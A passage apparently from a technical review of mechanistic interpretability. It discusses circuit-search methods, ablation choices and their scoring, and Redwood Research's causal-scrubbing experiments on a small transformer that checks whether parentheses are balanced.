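This corresponds to n rounds. In each round, the search extends each of k partial paths by each of m components, tests each extension using p units of computation, and then sorts the results. A path in GPT-2 small passes through at most 24 of the model's 156 components, so keeping ten paths would take at most 24 × 10 × 156 = 37,440 tests, about as many as ACDC needs. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest edge attribution patching as a faster substitute for the tests. A greedy search can discard a strong path because its first few steps look weak.

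*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this problem. The method moves the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. At each stage it multiplies the slopes along a path, then adds up the results to get the path's contribution. The contributions of all paths sum to the total change in the output.

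Their search first works backwards from the output, calculating an upper limit on the strength of any path from each neuron to the output. It then extends partial paths from the input, always choosing the one with the highest limit. When a finished path's exact contribution is at least as large as every remaining limit, no unexplored path can be stronger. On a laptop, the search took 11 minutes to find the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in a network with twelve layers of 128 neurons.

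For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested searches that kept only the most important edges or neurons in each layer. To find all the paths they wanted in a three-layer network, they had to list about 100 times as many paths when they kept edges and about 10,000 times as many when they kept neurons.

The exact search has no guaranteed running time, and it used up to 80 GB of memory on the twelve-layer network. For GPT-2 small, a single table of slopes between neurons would take 2.5 TB. The list of paths can also be too long to read. In the three-layer network, fewer than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, but 0.1% of that network's 1.6 billion paths is still 1.6 million.

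A path's contribution also differs from the effect of patching it. Liu and colleagues use a small network that computes a + b − ab, with a baseline of zero. Two paths lead through the product, one from a and one from b. Patching either one removes the whole product, so testing them separately counts the interaction twice. Their method assigns half of the interaction to each path. The contributions then add up correctly, but neither half is the effect of patching that path. Ranking paths by contribution can therefore suggest a hypothesis for causal scrubbing, but it can't substitute for the test, which makes large replacements on many paths at once.

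### Reducing the graph before the search

Another way to save time is to discard most of the network with a quick test and search only what remains. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduces Accelerated Path Patching, which scores each head by the size of its weights and activations, and separately by how much its activations differ between real and corrupted prompts. It then applies path patching only to the heads that do well on either score.

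The first step removed an average of 56% of the heads. Across five tasks and four models with up to seven billion weights, the whole procedure needed 2.45 to 14.87 times fewer arithmetic operations than path patching on the full model. The resulting circuits preserved an average of 70% of the model's preference for the right answer when all other heads received activations from the corrupted prompts, compared with 76% for full path patching.

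The two methods often chose different heads. Averaged over the tasks and models, the accelerated version found 64% of the heads in the full version's circuits, and 72% of the heads it selected were in those circuits. The shortcut doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the full version doesn't always find the best circuit either. Andersen and colleagues say this is partly because its heavy computation limited how many settings they could try on large models.

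*Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) extracts a subgraph from a single forward pass. On an ordinary processor, this was roughly a hundred times faster than testing every head in GPT-2 small once, which takes 145 passes. Disabling the subgraph and ten random sets of heads, to check that the subgraph matters more, brings the total to about a dozen passes. On repeated sequences, the method found several well-known heads reliably and others only sometimes. It can also miss long paths because it follows a fixed number of steps.

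*Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains the model itself so that fewer components carry the behaviour. This made exact edge tests 3.6 times faster. The saving is much larger for tests of pairs of edges, because the original circuits would typically require 55 times as many. Retraining took a median of 2.95 hours on one high-end graphics processor and up to 17.5 hours for one of the larger models, so it saves time overall only if the researcher plans many tests. The retrained circuit for the task with Mary and John had 24 heads in the median run and left out 9 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, so an explanation of the retrained model may be incomplete for the original.

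Conmy and colleagues recommend using ACDC for a fast, coarse first search for the circuit, then using causal scrubbing to test what information each node represents. The researcher may still have to merge nodes between the two steps, because even a circuit with few edges can have too many paths to scrub.

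## Why activations are resampled and how the result is scored

Causal scrubbing resamples the activations at unimportant nodes, replacing them with activations from other inputs. Many researchers use zeros or averages instead, which are simpler. Redwood Research argues that these replacements test different claims, and that only resampling tests the claim Redwood wants to test.

### What each replacement tests

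*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average over a dataset and the current input's deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling keeps the average and substitutes another input's deviation.

Suppose a network adds one node's activation to its output, and this activation is 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half.

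| Replacement | Claim it tests | Value used | Average squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The behaviour survives without this output | 0 | 26 |
| Mean | The behaviour needs only the average output | 5 | 1 |
| Resampling | The behaviour doesn't depend on which input produced the output | 4 or 6 | 2 |

The missing average accounts for 25 of the 26, and the missing deviation accounts for the other 1. Resampling leaves the output unchanged half the time and shifts it by 2 the other half.

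When researchers say that a network doesn't use an activation, Redwood thinks they must mean that the activation carries no information about the current input that matters for the task. The network's behaviour may still depend on the activation's usual range and spread. If the network never used the activation at all, replacing it with an enormous number would be safe, but that would break nearly any network. Resampling therefore replaces the activation with its value on a random other input, which has the usual range and spread but no connection to the right answer.

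Zero ablation can still be the right choice for other questions. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it to find out what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely.

### Redwood's three objections to zeros and averages

Both constants can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. If an activation is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, a value it never takes. The later parts of the network were not trained on that value, so the network may perform worse or better than it should.

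Mean ablation can also change measured performance arbitrarily. Redwood imagines a network that predicts a number, where setting one irrelevant activation to its average happens to raise the prediction by, say, 1. If the network normally guesses 2 too high on some examples, mean ablation increases the error to 3, and the irrelevant part seems useful. The part seems harmful on examples where the network normally guesses 2 too low, because the error shrinks to 1.

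Redwood's remaining objection is that replacing activations with constants removes variation the network may rely on. Its example is a network with three modules, M₁, M₂ and M₃, trained with *dropout*, which randomly sets some activations to zero. The network normally uses M₁ and M₂. If dropout disables M₂, the network uses M₃ instead and does almost as well.

Suppose M₂ and M₃ both output 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and the two answers are equally common. The network uses M₂'s output unless it is zero, in which case it uses M₃'s. M₂'s average output is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation both make the network switch to M₃. Accuracy stays at 100%, and M₂ seems to do nothing. With resampling, M₂'s output has the wrong sign half the time and the network still uses it, so accuracy falls to 50%. Redwood admits that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but it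 shows how replacing an activation with a constant can turn the network into a slightly different one.

### Optimal ablation

Resampling has its own problem, because the new activation carries information about the wrong input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* removes information the network needed, while *spoofing* inserts false information, which can make the network treat one input like another or give later parts contradictory signals. For example, if a head's activation normally encodes that "John" occurs twice, a resampled activation may encode that "Tom" does.

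Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. They replace the activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here M(x) is the network's normal output, M_A(x, a) is its output when a replaces the activation of component A, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. There is no formula for the best constant, so the method starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

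On average, no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage than the best constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage from each value it might take, and each value does at least as much damage as the best constant. In the network that adds 4 or 6 to its output, the best constant is 5, which is also the mean. In a real network, the best constant and the mean can be very different.

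Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. For the median head or MLP layer, the loss increase from optimal ablation was 11.1% of that from zeroing, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. All four methods remove all the component's information about the current input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss from the other three to spoofing. By this reckoning, spoofing causes about 82% of the loss increase from resampling a typical component.

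This is a good reason not to treat the damage from resampling as a measure of the useful information in a component, but it doesn't show that causal scrubbing should use optimal constants. In the dropout example, the best constant for M₂ is zero, so optimal ablation would rate M₂ as unimportant. Li and Janson ask how well the network could do without a component, whereas causal scrubbing has to test whether the network, as it stands, uses the component's information. A single constant also can't test a claim about an important node, because the node's activation still has to vary with the feature it supposedly represents.

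### How much the choice changes results

Zero and mean ablation often agree when average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to disable the units most responsive to grammar in seven language models, then compared the drops in accuracy. The correlation between the drops was at least 0.988 in five models, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero. The methods also agreed fairly closely in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where mean ablation of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B did about nine-tenths as much damage as zeroing them on two sets of maths problems.

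In other cases, changing the ablation method reverses the conclusion. The forum post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a search for the attention head that drives a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated words. Zeroing one head reduced the feature's activation by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head increased it by 7%. The author had drafted a write-up of the supposed circuit before trying mean ablation. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling.

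Zeroing can also make a circuit seem better than it is. In one test on a Llama model with three billion weights, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept a selected set of heads and zeroed the rest. The model still performed well, but disabling the selected heads instead did relatively little harm. The paper suggests that other heads may do the same work, or that zeroing them removes interference.

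In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) compared resampling with mean ablation in an image-recognition network with 12 blocks. The two methods ranked the blocks almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), but resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none. They expected this because resampling typically moves an activation about √2 times as far as mean ablation does. The same ratio appears in the network that adds 4 or 6, where the average squared change is 2 with resampling and 1 with mean ablation.

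As a control, they also applied a change of exactly the same size as each mean ablation, but with its components shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. Averaged over the blocks, the control lowered accuracy by almost the same amount as the ablation, to within 0.05 percentage points. The damage therefore mostly reflected how sensitive the network was to changes at that position. In another network, DeiT-Small, the ablations and their controls differed by several percentage points in some layers, so the control can detect a loss of content when there is one.

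Scores for whole circuits vary too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored known circuits on a scale where 0 means no better than an empty circuit and 1 means as good as the full model. They resampled activations from a matched prompt instead of a random one.

| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
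| Code documentation, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Code documentation, found by ACDC (129 edges) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |

On the documentation task, the circuit found by hand does better than ACDC's circuit with mean ablation but worse with resampling. With optimal ablation, the two do almost equally well.

Resampling doesn't guarantee that candidate circuits are ranked correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) made controlled edits to known circuits to get several candidates of equal size, then checked how well each one reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. Even when activations were resampled from other prompts, the usual score sometimes ranked the worse circuit above the better one.

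Some of this sensitivity comes from disabling only one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when other heads are disabled. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by their individual effects scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement. Ranking them by the effects of disabling heads in combination scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements tested. Where no such method exists, researchers can at least report the results for several replacements side by side, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does for a fixed set of heads.

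### Loss recovered

After the swaps, the researcher has the average loss of the scrubbed model and needs to decide whether it is good. Redwood puts it on a scale from a baseline loss (0%) to the original model's loss (100%):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%$$

The usual baseline is the model's loss on shuffled labels, where each output is scored against the correct answer for another input. Causal scrubbing would give the same loss for the hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to the correct answers.

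In Redwood's test on a transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, the original loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss was 4.30. The most detailed hypothesis gave a scrubbed loss of 1.22, so the loss recovered was

$$\frac{4.30 - 1.22}{4.30 - 0.0003} \approx 72\%$$

The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. If the swaps had raised the loss to 5, the score would have been −16%, worse than random labels. A score above 100% means the scrubbed model did better than the original. This can happen when swaps break up harmful interference, as with the neuron that represents two features. Drawing the two halves of its interference term separately reduced the loss from 3.27 to 1.93. If the loss of 18 from representing neither feature is set as 0%, the score is 109%. Redwood says the percentage helps in comparing losses but is not very meaningful as a fraction, and one of the developers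 later admitted to being confused about how to interpret it.

Other circuit scores have the same form and the same problem, especially when the baseline is close to the original. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that 125 of its 817 scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives an example from a single multiple-choice question, measuring the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The model scored −0.04 on the real question and −0.16 on an altered version used as the baseline, while the circuit scored 0.10. This gave the circuit a normalised score of 2.15, even though it had behaved differently from the model. *Query Circuits* therefore uses a score that falls as the circuit's result moves away from the model's in either direction, and this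 circuit scores 0.

### A constant guess that beats the scrubbed model

Only 26% of the sequences in the parenthesis dataset are balanced. A program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

$$-0.26 \ln 0.26 - 0.74 \ln 0.74 \approx 0.573$$

This is less than half of the scrubbed model's loss of 1.22. On Redwood's scale, the constant guess would recover 87% of the loss, even though it ignores the parentheses.

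The shuffled baseline is high because the original model is extremely confident. With shuffled labels, its answer is wrong about 38% of the time, so an average loss of 4.30 means the loss must be about 11 per wrong answer. This corresponds to giving the answer the shuffled label marks as correct a probability of around one in 70,000. Redwood chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, including its confidence in them.

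One of the researchers behind the test pointed out the problem after publication and wrote that the original post should probably have included the comparison. The researcher still considered the result meaningful. Causal scrubbing preserves the variation in the activations, so the scrubbed model remains very confident even when it is wrong. The researcher expected that rescaling its outputs would make it much better than a constant guess.

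A rough calculation supports this. The scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. A model that is right 82% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9% has a loss of about 1.24, close to the measured loss. Lowering that probability to 82% would reduce the loss to 0.47, below the loss from the constant guess.

Another reader accepted that such a score could be useful, but thought nobody else should be expected to care about it without very extensive justification. That seems fair, since "72%" alone doesn't show whether the scrubbed model lacks information or is just overconfident. Also reporting the raw losses and the accuracy would distinguish the two cases.

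The choice of baseline can change the score completely. If the constant guess were 0%, the same scrubbed loss of 1.22 would score −113%.

Redwood's other main test used a different baseline. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* defines 0% as the loss when only the induction heads' outputs come from another text and the rest of the model runs normally. This loss was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the original model, so the scale covers a difference of 0.053. If the baseline had been shuffled labels with a loss of 5, disabling the induction heads completely would already recover about 99%, leaving only about one percentage point to distinguish hypotheses about them. The narrower baseline makes sense for studying these heads, but its percentages can't be compared with those from the parenthesis test.

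### Comparing averages or individual outputs

Redwood compares the average loss before and after scrubbing, so a hypothesis can score 100% even if the swaps change the model's output on every input. A reader of the original post illustrated this with a network that computes sin(x) and is scored on data where the correct answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, its average squared error is ½. If the swaps made the network compute cos(x) instead, the error would still be ½, and the hypothesis would recover 100% of the loss. Comparing the outputs directly would show an average squared difference of 1.

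One of Redwood's authors replied that the researcher had chosen the wrong behaviour to explain. To find out why the network computes sin(x), the researcher should measure how far its output is from sin(x). Using squared error on this data means explaining why the network does as badly as it does, and a network that computed cos(x) would do equally badly.

The reader answered that nobody knows in advance what function a real network computes, but anyone can compare its outputs before and after scrubbing, even without labels. They suggested favouring hypotheses that keep both the loss and the outputs close to the original model's. The disagreement matters most when the original model makes many errors, because as its loss approaches zero, a scrubbed model with the same loss has to give nearly the same outputs.

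Redwood's main objection to requiring a hypothesis to match every output is that the hypothesis would have to explain noise. For example, it would have to account for the exact outputs of a network with random weights, even though that network does nothing interesting. The neuron with two features is a milder case. Replacing its interference with the interference from a random input leaves the expected loss unchanged, so the hypothesis scores 100%, but the average squared change in the output is about 5.4.

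The author conceded that comparing outputs would let fewer false explanations pass, though it would still miss parts of the network that cancel each other out. The author also noted that researchers care about loss in itself but rarely about a distance between outputs, and recommended checking several measures. If a hypothesis does well on one measure and badly on all the others, the researcher has probably tailored it to that one.

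A possible compromise is to look at the loss on each example, as researchers at Redwood later began to do. This would detect the change from sin(x) to cos(x), since the squared error at x = 0 rises from 0 to 1, but it would miss a change from sin(x) to −sin(x), since the squared error stays the same at every x.

Zhang and colleagues show that averaging over prompts can hide a circuit's failures in a real model. With mean ablation, four circuits for the task with Mary and John made the same choice as GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In one set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 errors, so a circuit could disagree with the model on all 225 and still agree with it 99% of the time. Three of the four circuits came from searches for circuits that match the model's full output distribution. Comparing outputs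 therefore helps little if the researcher then averages over prompts that the model nearly always gets right.

Many of these errors had traceable causes, so an explanation could not safely ignore them as noise. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a type of token position to the circuit found by hand. On new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random extensions of the same size did less well. The additions made the explanation much longer, since the original circuit had only 26 heads.

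## A test on a transformer that checks parentheses

In 2022, Redwood Research tested nine hypotheses about a very small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, meaning that every parenthesis has a proper partner, as in (()) but not in )(. The researchers had already worked out by hand how they thought the model did this. They wrote their account as a formal hypothesis and added claims to it a few at a time. The most detailed of the nine hypotheses recovered 72% of the loss.

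### The model and its algorithm

The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and it accepts up to 40 parentheses. Unlike GPT-2, it lets every position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The sequence starts with one special token and ends with another. The model gives its answer at the start token, which is at position 0, so the first parenthesis is at position 1.

The researchers trained the model on 100,000 labelled sequences. Most were random, but some were tricky ones designed to fool other models. The experiments used only random sequences, which the model classifies correctly 99.99% of the time. The model is less accurate on the tricky ones, and a behaviour is harder to explain when a model doesn't reliably have it.

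You can check a sequence by reading it from right to left and tracking the nesting depth. Add one for each close parenthesis and subtract one for each open parenthesis. The sequence is balanced if it passes two tests:

- *Equal count*: the depth is zero at the end, so there are as many open parentheses as close ones.
- *Horizon*: the depth never goes below zero on the way.

Redwood's account of the model differs from this in two ways. First, the model tracks proportions instead of depth. Let p_i be the share of parentheses from position i to the end that are open. The counts of open and close parentheses are equal if p₁ is one half, and the horizon test passes if p_i is at most one half at every position.

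Second, the model combines the equal-count test with a check that the first parenthesis is open. We can call this combination the *start-and-count* test. The extra check is logically unnecessary because if a sequence has equal counts but starts with a close parenthesis, the depth must be −1 just before the last step, so the sequence has already failed the horizon test.

| Sequence | Equal count | Starts open | Horizon | Balanced |
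|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | pass | yes | pass | yes |
|)) | fail | yes | pass | no |
|)( | pass | yes | fail | no |
| )(() | pass | no | fail | no |

The researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. They assigned the steps as follows:

1. At each position, head 0.0 attends about equally to that position and all later ones. Open and close parentheses make it write in opposite directions, so its output encodes p_i.
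2. The MLP layers in the first two layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no answers. They compute the start-and-count test at position 1 and the horizon test separately at every position.
3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the start-and-count result from position 1 to position 0.
4. Head 2.1 checks whether the horizon test passed everywhere and writes the result to position 0.

An earlier measurement had shown that this account was imperfect. The researchers estimated how far heads 2.0 and 2.1 each pushed the model towards the answer "balanced". Head 2.0 should treat sequences that fail only the horizon test as balanced, but it treated about half of them as unbalanced. Head 2.1 missed some horizon failures in sequences that failed both tests.

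### Which heads affect the answer directly

The table summarises the experiments. Each one used 2,000 scrubbed runs, and the standard errors of the losses are between 0.03 and 0.07. As before, 0% corresponds to the loss with shuffled labels, which is 4.30.

| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compute equal count, and head 2.1 computes horizon | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
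| 1b | 1a with start-and-count instead of equal count | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | 1b plus the sources of heads 1.0 and 2.0's information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | 2a plus a formula for head 0.0's output | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b plus a separate claim about each position that feeds head 2.1 | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a with an adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 3c | 3a with the input at each position split into several terms | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
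| 3d | 3a with the input at each position split into two terms | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Experiment 1a tested the hypothesis that only three of the terms that add up to the final residual stream at position 0 matter: those from heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1. Each run used five sequences. The first was the reference, which supplied the correct answer. The outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 came from a second and a third sequence, respectively, which both agreed with the reference on equal count. Head 2.1's output came from a fourth sequence that agreed with the reference on the horizon test, and every other term came from a fifth, random sequence.

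This recovered 88% of the loss, but the scrubbed model called too many sequences unbalanced. Its average loss was 1.31 on balanced sequences and 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The rule for heads 1.0 and 2.0 was part of the cause. When the reference was balanced, the rule allowed these heads' outputs to come from a sequence like )((), which has equal counts but starts with a close parenthesis. Both heads treat such a sequence as unbalanced.

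Experiment 1b replaced equal count with start-and-count, which rules out these swaps, and the loss on balanced sequences fell to 0.65. The new rule also permits some swaps that 1a did not. For example, if the reference has unequal counts, the heads' outputs may now also come from )((). The added swaps could have raised the loss on unbalanced sequences if the heads didn't treat sequences like this as failures, but that loss fell slightly, to 0.18. This is good evidence that the model checks the first parenthesis, even though a correct algorithm wouldn't need to.

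The researchers pointed out that nobody could have detected this mistake from the 88% alone. Equal count and start-and-count agree on most sequences, so a hypothesis that includes the wrong one still scores well. They suggested running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether one component is scrubbed, to find out which swaps lower the score most.

### Tracing the count back to head 0.0

Experiment 1b treated everything that feeds heads 1.0 and 2.0 as part of those heads. Experiment 2a added the claim that these heads depend only on head 0.0's output at position 1 and whether the first parenthesis is open. Head 0.0's output could come from any sequence with the right start-and-count result, and the first parenthesis could come from another sequence that began the same way, even if its counts differed. The heads' remaining inputs came from random sequences.

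Loss recovered fell from 93% to 88%. As a control, the researchers took head 0.0's output on these paths from a random sequence, and this still recovered 84%. The claim about head 0.0 therefore accounts for only four percentage points, and most of the 88% comes from the other parts of the hypothesis.

Experiment 2b added a formula for the output of head 0.0. Suppose the head writes a vector h_open for each open parenthesis and h_close for each close one, and averages them with equal weights. Its output at a position with proportion p is then

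$$p\,h_{\text{open}} + (1-p)\,h_{\text{close}} = \frac{h_{\text{open}} + h_{\text{close}}}{2} + (2p-1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

The first term on the right is the same for every sequence, so all the information about p is in the second term, which always lies along a single line. The model's weights fit this description well. The vectors for open parentheses point in almost the same direction wherever the parenthesis is, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.994 to their average (1 means exactly the same direction). The average vectors for open and close parentheses point in nearly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.995.

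The researchers split head 0.0's real output into the second term and an error, then replaced the error with one from a random sequence. The score stayed at 88%, which supports the claim that the head encodes p along this line. This result adds no support for the claim that the head computes the right p for each sequence, since a mistake there would already have lowered the score in 2a.

### A separate sequence for every position

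Experiment 3a returned to 1b and added detail about head 2.1 instead. The hypothesis was that this head depends only on whether the horizon test passes at each position. Its input at position 1 could therefore come from one sequence, its input at position 2 from another, and so on, as long as each sequence gave the right test result at the position it supplied.

The researchers had to restrict these swaps a little. A sequence could supply position i only if it had at least i parentheses, because otherwise head 2.1 might receive several end markers at once. They also swapped one position at a time and looked for patterns in the sequences that caused high losses. They found that the input at the end marker carries information about the last parenthesis, so they required the sequences to agree on that parenthesis too.

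The score fell to 77%. Balanced sequences, which make up 26% of the data, had an average loss of 3.61 and so contributed about 0.94 of the total loss of 0.97.

This is a severe test because head 2.1 detects a failure at any position. Suppose the head wrongly registers a failure for 2% of the inputs that pass the horizon test at their own position. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 2% with one draw, but 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, with 40 independent draws. A single false alarm can change the model's output from a confident "balanced" to a confident "unbalanced".

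These false alarms occur because head 0.0 attends mostly to the current and later positions but also slightly to earlier ones, so its output at position i partly reflects what came before. This is harmless in an ordinary run on a balanced sequence. In a scrubbed run, however, the input at position i may come from a sequence that passes at i but fails somewhere earlier, and traces of that failure reach head 2.1.

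Experiment 3b corrected for this by using an adjusted proportion. For a sequence of length n and a position q, let b be the share of attention that head 0.0 pays to the positions before q. The researchers estimated b from the head's attention pattern for each position and length. Then

$$p_{\text{adj}} = b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\,p_{\text{after}}$$

where p_before is the proportion of open parentheses before q, and p_after is the proportion from q onwards. The adjusted horizon test passes if p_adj is at most one half.

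For example, take five open parentheses followed by `)()()`. From position 6 onwards, two of the five parentheses are open, so p_after is 0.4 and the original test passes there. All the earlier parentheses are open, so if b is 0.2, the adjusted proportion is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the adjusted test fails. Under 3a, this sequence could supply position 6 in a run where every position was supposed to pass, but under 3b it can't.

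The adjusted test still gives the right answer for every sequence. The overall proportion p₁ is also a weighted average of p_before and p_after, with a weight of (q − 1)/n on p_before. Subtracting it from the adjusted proportion gives

$$p_{\text{adj}} - p_1 = \left(\frac{q-1}{n} - b\right)\left(p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}\right)$$

The first bracket is positive for every q after the first, because the head attends less to an earlier position than to a later one. If the counts are equal, p₁ is one half, so the adjusted proportion is above one half exactly when p_after is greater than p_before, that is, when p_after is above one half. If the counts are unequal, the sequence fails the start-and-count test anyway.

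This adjustment raised the score from 77% to 84%, and the improvement came from balanced sequences. It didn't help in the simpler setting of 1b, where the loss was 0.33 with the adjusted test and 0.30 without it, a difference within the margin of error. The imprecise test had little effect on the results until the hypothesis allowed a separate draw at every position.

Experiments 3c and 3d went back to the unadjusted proportion and split the input at each position into terms of the residual stream. In 3d, the outputs of the first attention layer and both MLP layers came from one sequence with the right horizon result, and the rest came from a random sequence. In 3c, each of those three outputs came from its own sequence. These hypotheses are more specific than the one in 3a and should have been harder to satisfy, but they scored 81% and 84%. Mixing terms from several sequences dilutes the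 false alarms, and the researchers didn't accept the higher scores as legitimate.

### Fifty-one inputs

Experiment 4 combined the claims of 2b about heads 1.0 and 2.0 with those of 3b about head 2.1. According to Redwood Research, each run of the combined hypothesis could use up to 51 different inputs:

| Part of the model | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | 4 |
| Head 2.0 | 4 |
| Head 2.1, one for each position | 42 |
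| All other terms in the final sum | 1 |

The 42 positions are the 40 parentheses and the two markers. The model has far more than 51 paths if each component is drawn as a separate node at each position. In each layer, a path can skip attention or arrive through either of two heads from any of 42 positions, which makes 85 options. It can then pass through the MLP layer or skip it, which doubles the options to 170. Over three layers, this gives 170³, or about 4.9 million, paths to the answer. The hypothesis needs so few inputs because it merges most of these paths or treats them as unimportant.

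The researchers observed that the combined loss of 1.22, which is higher than that of a constant guess, was roughly the sum of the losses from 2b and 3b, 0.53 and 0.68. But both already include the 0.30 loss from 1b. If the two sets of extra claims had raised the loss independently, the total would have been closer to 0.30 + 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.91. Together, the swaps seem to raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

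### What the explanation left out

Redwood Research concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong in several ways, because it either missed routes that information takes or described some features imprecisely. The researchers identified a possible missing route through head 1.1, which the hypothesis treats as unimportant. This head seems to detect some horizon failures and copy this information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. This would help explain why head 2.0 rejected half of the sequences that failed only the horizon test. It would also explain part of the drop from 1b to 2a, since 2a randomises this information.

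The explanation also didn't specify how the MLP layers turn proportions into test results, or which neurons they use. It treated head 0.0's attention as more regular than it is. The researchers could have modelled the irregularities one position at a time, which would probably have raised the score and might have helped predict which sequences fool the model, but they preferred a simpler account that people could understand.

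The researchers' sense of how well they understood the model did not predict the score well. Some refinements they expected to help made little difference, while small errors in the inputs to head 2.1 greatly lowered the score.

### Later work on small models

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) reported a higher score in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a six-layer transformer, with one head per layer, to find the path from the root of a tree to a given goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. In their explanation, the model starts at the goal and moves up one edge in each layer after the first, so the head in the fourth layer, for example, should output the node three edges above the goal. To test this, they replaced each head's output with its output on another tree with the same node in that position.

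For paths of up to five edges, this recovered close to 100% of the performance. On longer paths, the explanation still fitted the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model confidently wrong. Brinkmann and colleagues found that these heads can also favour next steps that aren't dead ends. Their score isn't comparable with Redwood's 72% because its baseline is a model that rates every output equally, and because the swaps tested each head's output without also scrubbing the inputs used to compute it.

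*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a model trained on Python code that has a mechanism much like head 0.0. The task is to close a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. They also predicted that unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with two brackets. Both predictions held for the complete model, so an explanation can predict specific errors without being fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

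Redwood's findings about one trained model may not apply to another that is just as accurate, because a different training run could produce a different mechanism for the same task. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examined small transformers trained on several types of parentheses. Those that performed almost perfectly typically had attention patterns that did not resemble a stack, the list of unclosed parentheses that a programmer would use. The paper also proves that such patterns can be optimal for sequences of any length in a restricted kind of two-layer transformer.

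Full explanations are still rare even for tiny models. *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection from the Alignment Research Center, contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest model that the collection's creators believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

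## Tests on language models, and what a partial score shows

In 2022, Redwood Research also used causal scrubbing to study induction heads in a small language model trained on web text. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, "Dursley" consists of three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". When a passage about Mr. Dursley reaches "Mrs. Durs", the induction heads raise the probability of "ley".

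The standard account, which Elhage and colleagues proposed, involves two heads in different layers:

1. A *previous-token head* in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "ley" then holds a record that "urs" came just before it.
2. An induction head in the second layer forms a query at the latest "urs". This matches the key at the earlier "ley", so the head attends there.
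3. The head's value carries the identity of "ley" to the output.

### Testing the standard account

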